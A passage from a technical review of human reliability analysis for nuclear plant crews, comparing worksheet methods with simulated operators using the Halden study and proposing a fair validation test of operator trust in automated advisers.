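The complex version of the accident comes closest to the night-shift scene. Two of the three level gauges used for the 12% rule were stuck at higher readings, so the condition for feed and bleed never appeared to be met. Real crews took anywhere from five minutes to more than 50 to start it, and most took 25 to 45. ADS-IDAC can represent an operator who forms a false belief from a bad gauge, but Coyne instead gave the simulated crew a timer that started feed and bleed when it ran out, regardless of the water level or what the crew believed. He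 used six timer settings to cover the variation among the real crews. The timer reproduces when crews acted but does not represent how they came to doubt the gauges, which an analyst would need to know to predict whether they would doubt an adviser that read the same gauges.

After seeing the logs, Coyne corrected the plant model, loosened the procedure and gave the virtual operators new rules, such as a reluctance to pump cold water into a hot steam generator. Seven branching rules then reproduced the range of crew behavior in the base version, and ten did so in the complex version. Simulating every combination for the base version could have taken more than 30 days on one computer, so he ran selected combinations to match each crew. He writes that matching the crews this way does not validate the model's ability to predict, and he calls the validation extremely limited. He did not try to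 calculate the probabilities of the accident sequences, so his test produced no HEPs to compare with those from a worksheet.

### How static methods fared at Halden

A large test of static methods compared their predictions with the same crews' performance. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the test, in which 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform on 15 human failure events, nine in tube ruptures and six in losses of feedwater. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. Halden's staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw how the crews had done.

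The report does not assess ADS-IDAC, although Coyne had sent in his predictions. It covers SPAR-H, THERP and other methods in which an analyst scores or describes a task, so it does not directly compare a worksheet with a simulated operator.

The worksheets' HEPs for the same event varied greatly from one method to another, despite detailed descriptions of the scenarios and strict definitions of failure. Several analyses gave low HEPs to the hardest events, including ones that crews often failed. In some cases the analysts had identified the right difficulties but had not adjusted the HEP for them. Many analyses ranked the events in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave events of very different difficulty HEPs less than a factor of ten apart. No method's HEPs were consistently too high or too low, although the NRC points out that regulators often assume that some methods are inherently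 cautious and use them for screening.

Crews varied a great deal, though analysts also tended to assume that good procedures keep them within narrow limits. Analysts who ignored the thinking crews do while following procedures could underestimate the HEP. HUNTER's virtual operator follows a script, so it is open to the same objection.

In the study's losses of feedwater, every crew that failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out started it before the core was damaged. Most analyst teams had applied THERP's dependence levels to this second chance, and their HEPs were too pessimistic. Even THERP's moderate level puts the chance of a second failure above 14%. The NRC suggests that analysts weigh the effect of the first failure against the new information that arrives afterwards. It criticises the usual emphasis on static conditions, such as whether the same crew does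 both tasks in the same place. The result bears on trust because an operator who follows wrong advice and then watches the water level fall is in a similar position to those crews. A simulation is better suited than a worksheet to tracking what that operator learns.

Analysts who use the same method can also disagree. Two analysts in an earlier example rated the adviser's interface differently on SPAR-H and reached HEPs of 0.2 and 1. The Halden study did not examine repeatability, because that would have required several teams per method. A later American study did, and *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) compares teams that used the same method. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance and to their own knowledge and experience. It reports that calculated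 and experimental results differ by a factor approaching 1,000.

These results weaken the case for the worksheet as a dependable default, but they do not show that simulation is better. A simulation also depends on its analyst, who chooses the branching rules, timer settings and multipliers. Nobody has had several teams each build a virtual operator for the same event and compared the results.

### Obstacles to checking failure probabilities

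Most serious errors are too rare for their probability to be measured by counting failures. The NRC calculated empirical HEPs by updating a Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral starting point, with the number of crews that failed. No failures among 14 crews gives a 90% range for the HEP of about 0.0001 to 0.13, and almost any worksheet's estimate could fall within it. Seven failures among 14 gives a range of about 0.30 to 0.70. The study could therefore show that a method was too optimistic about hard tasks, but it could hardly distinguish between methods on easy ones. If the true HEP is 0.001, it would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it is not much higher.

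HUNTER's thousands of simulated runs show only what the model implies, so they do not solve this problem. Checking whether the model is right requires data from real operators.

Wrong advice is more promising to study because participants in the Berlin experiments followed it so often that even a few dozen crews could give a useful estimate. But a single early error made the Berlin students much less likely to follow wrong advice later, so a researcher cannot simply repeat the trial with the same people.

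A second obstacle is that researchers have not agreed on how to combine the HEPs of single steps into the HEP of a whole human failure event. Boring and colleagues gave this as a reason for modelling only times in the tube rupture. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, each with an HEP of 0.01. The chance of at least one error is 0.18. If only two of the steps affect the pump, the chance of an error that matters is 0.02, and if the operator notices and corrects half of those errors, it is 0.01. The same step HEPs give three different results, depending on which errors are counted. A static method avoids the problem by assigning an HEP to the whole event.

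Counting the simulated runs that end in damage also avoids the need for a formula, but the result then depends on how often the virtual operator notices a mistake and recovers, and that rate needs its own evidence. In the night-shift scene, the decision to stop the pump is a single step, but the risk model needs the probability that the pump stays off long enough to cause damage.

The third obstacle is that a model with many factors can fit the same data in several ways. Suppose that 81% of operators follow a wrong recommendation. One model explains this with trust of 0.80 and checks that miss the error one time in 20:

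0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81

Another assumes trust of only 0.62 and checks that miss half of the errors:

0.62 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.81

Both models fit the observation, but a change in working practice can distinguish them. If the plant requires every operator to check the advice, the first model predicts that 5% will still follow the wrong advice, and the second predicts 50%. The second model is plausible, because some of the students in Berlin opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

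Simulator logs provide little of the evidence needed to validate a simulated operator. They record alarms and control movements, but Coyne found that they did not show when a crew had started a procedure or why it had paused. He recommends adding observers' notes. For a study of automated advice, those notes would have to include which instruments the operators looked at before they acted.

### Judging a trust model

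*Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2023) proposes criteria for comparing models and applies them to models of trust in automation. Conceptual models, which set out the causes of trust, explain it well but are hard to test because they are hard to turn into measurements. Computational models are easier to test and predict better, but they include only some of the causes and explain less.

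Guo and Yang's Beta model predicts the trust ratings of people it was not fitted to, using only successes and failures, but it leaves out workload and the adviser's warnings. IDAC has 50 factors and can describe how a crew reasons its way to a mistake, but few experiments could show that one of those factors has the wrong weight. A risk analyst should prefer the model that predicts reliance in a new event, even if it leaves out some causes. An analyst deciding what to change, such as training or the display, also needs a model that includes the right causes.

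### Students, small simulators and synthetic operators

One way to get more data is to use a simpler simulator and people who are easier to recruit. The Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) does this with two simulators, Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Its data include 20 students and 20 professional operators on Rancor, and 16 of each on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives* reports that standard statistical distributions fitted the times more often in abnormal and emergency procedures than in routine ones, which is useful for simulating accidents.

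Students and professionals can differ. For the elementary task of selecting a setting, Park and colleagues fitted the same type of distribution to both groups in an abnormal procedure, but different types in one of the emergency procedures. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance. Even if students worked at the same pace as professionals, they might not rely on an adviser to the same degree, because they know less about which water levels are plausible. A researcher would have to compare how much the two groups rely on the adviser.

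Park and colleagues also suggest a sound way to test HUNTER, which is to calibrate it on crews in one accident, such as a loss of feedwater, and then predict their performance in another, such as a tube rupture. Coyne did this in the opposite order. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coupling in the HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, still listed validation on full-scale simulators, with real plant procedures, as a next step.

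The NRC runs a similar programme that begins with novices and repeats some of the work with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (2022), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments in which participants worked as reactor operators in a crew of three. The automation either waited for the operator's consent or acted unless the operator objected. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two modes, but participants' general disposition to trust automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they interacted with it. This favours the static worksheet. One of the experiments also measured dependence on the automation separately from trust ratings, as any test of a trust simulation would have to do.

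Another proposal is to use synthetic operators. ACT-R, the model of memory and attention inside NuHF-Claw, can work through a task as a person might, and TEAM-SimHRA uses language models to play a whole control room team. Such operators are cheap, and a researcher can show them a first error as many times as necessary. But they can't validate a virtual operator, because they are virtual operators too and must also be compared with people. Language models have probably also learned from published accounts of complacency and of distrust after errors, so they may reproduce famous results without being able to predict new ones. They may also behave more alike than real crews do, which would repeat Coyne's underestimate of the variation. Synthetic operators are probably most useful before anyone books a simulator, for finding scenarios in which two trust models make different predictions.

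### A fair test against a worksheet

Halden's design is a good basis for a fair test. Boring, Forester and colleagues stress that the study compared methods with data, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly compared methods with one another. Analysts should submit their predictions before the crews perform, and at least two teams should use each method so that differences between teams are visible. Each team should receive the same data from one accident for calibration and then make predictions for a different one.

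The test needs more than two competitors, because a simulation could beat a worksheet for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Competitor | What its result would show |
|---|---|
| Worksheet with one HEP for following wrong advice | How far a fixed value goes |
| Worksheet with separate HEPs before and after the crew has seen an error | Whether a second worksheet is enough |
| Simulation with constant trust | What the plant model and timing contribute |
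| Simulation with changing trust | What the update rule adds |

The accident could be a loss of feedwater in which an adviser makes ten recommendations and is wrong on the third and the eighth because of a failed level sensor. Some crews would learn of the first error from the plant within minutes, and others only after the event. A third group would have to check every recommendation. A trust simulation should predict how the crews' behaviour differs between these conditions, and the third condition would help to separate models that fit the same data for different reasons. Researchers would record whether an operator looked at an instrument that could have contradicted the advice, whether the operator followed the advice, and whether the crew recovered. They would ask about trust afterwards, because asking during the event might change it.

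One suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an operator follows wrong advice and the outcome, which is 1 if the operator followed it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the worked example with two errors, operators follow the second piece of wrong advice with a probability of 0.765 if they missed the first error and 0.632 if they caught it, or 0.720 overall. A worksheet that gives 0.720 for everyone would score 0.202 on average, and a perfectly accurate simulation would score 0.198, only 2% better. If operators react to an error as strongly as in the version with a failure weight of 10, the worksheet would score 0.223 and the simulation 0.203, a difference of 9%.

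The researchers would need about 430 operators to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.765 and 0.632 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 90 to detect the stronger reaction. Halden had 14 crews. A realistic plan would therefore test several hundred students on a simulator such as Rancor, then a smaller group of licensed crews on a full-scale simulator to see whether the results carry over.

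A worksheet with separate HEPs for operators who have and have not caught an error could equal the simulation's score if its analyst chose 0.632 and 0.765. To do better, the simulation would have to predict such values correctly for an accident in which nobody had measured them. The organisers should also decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the extra work, and score the times and recoveries separately so that a good plant model cannot hide a poor model of trust.
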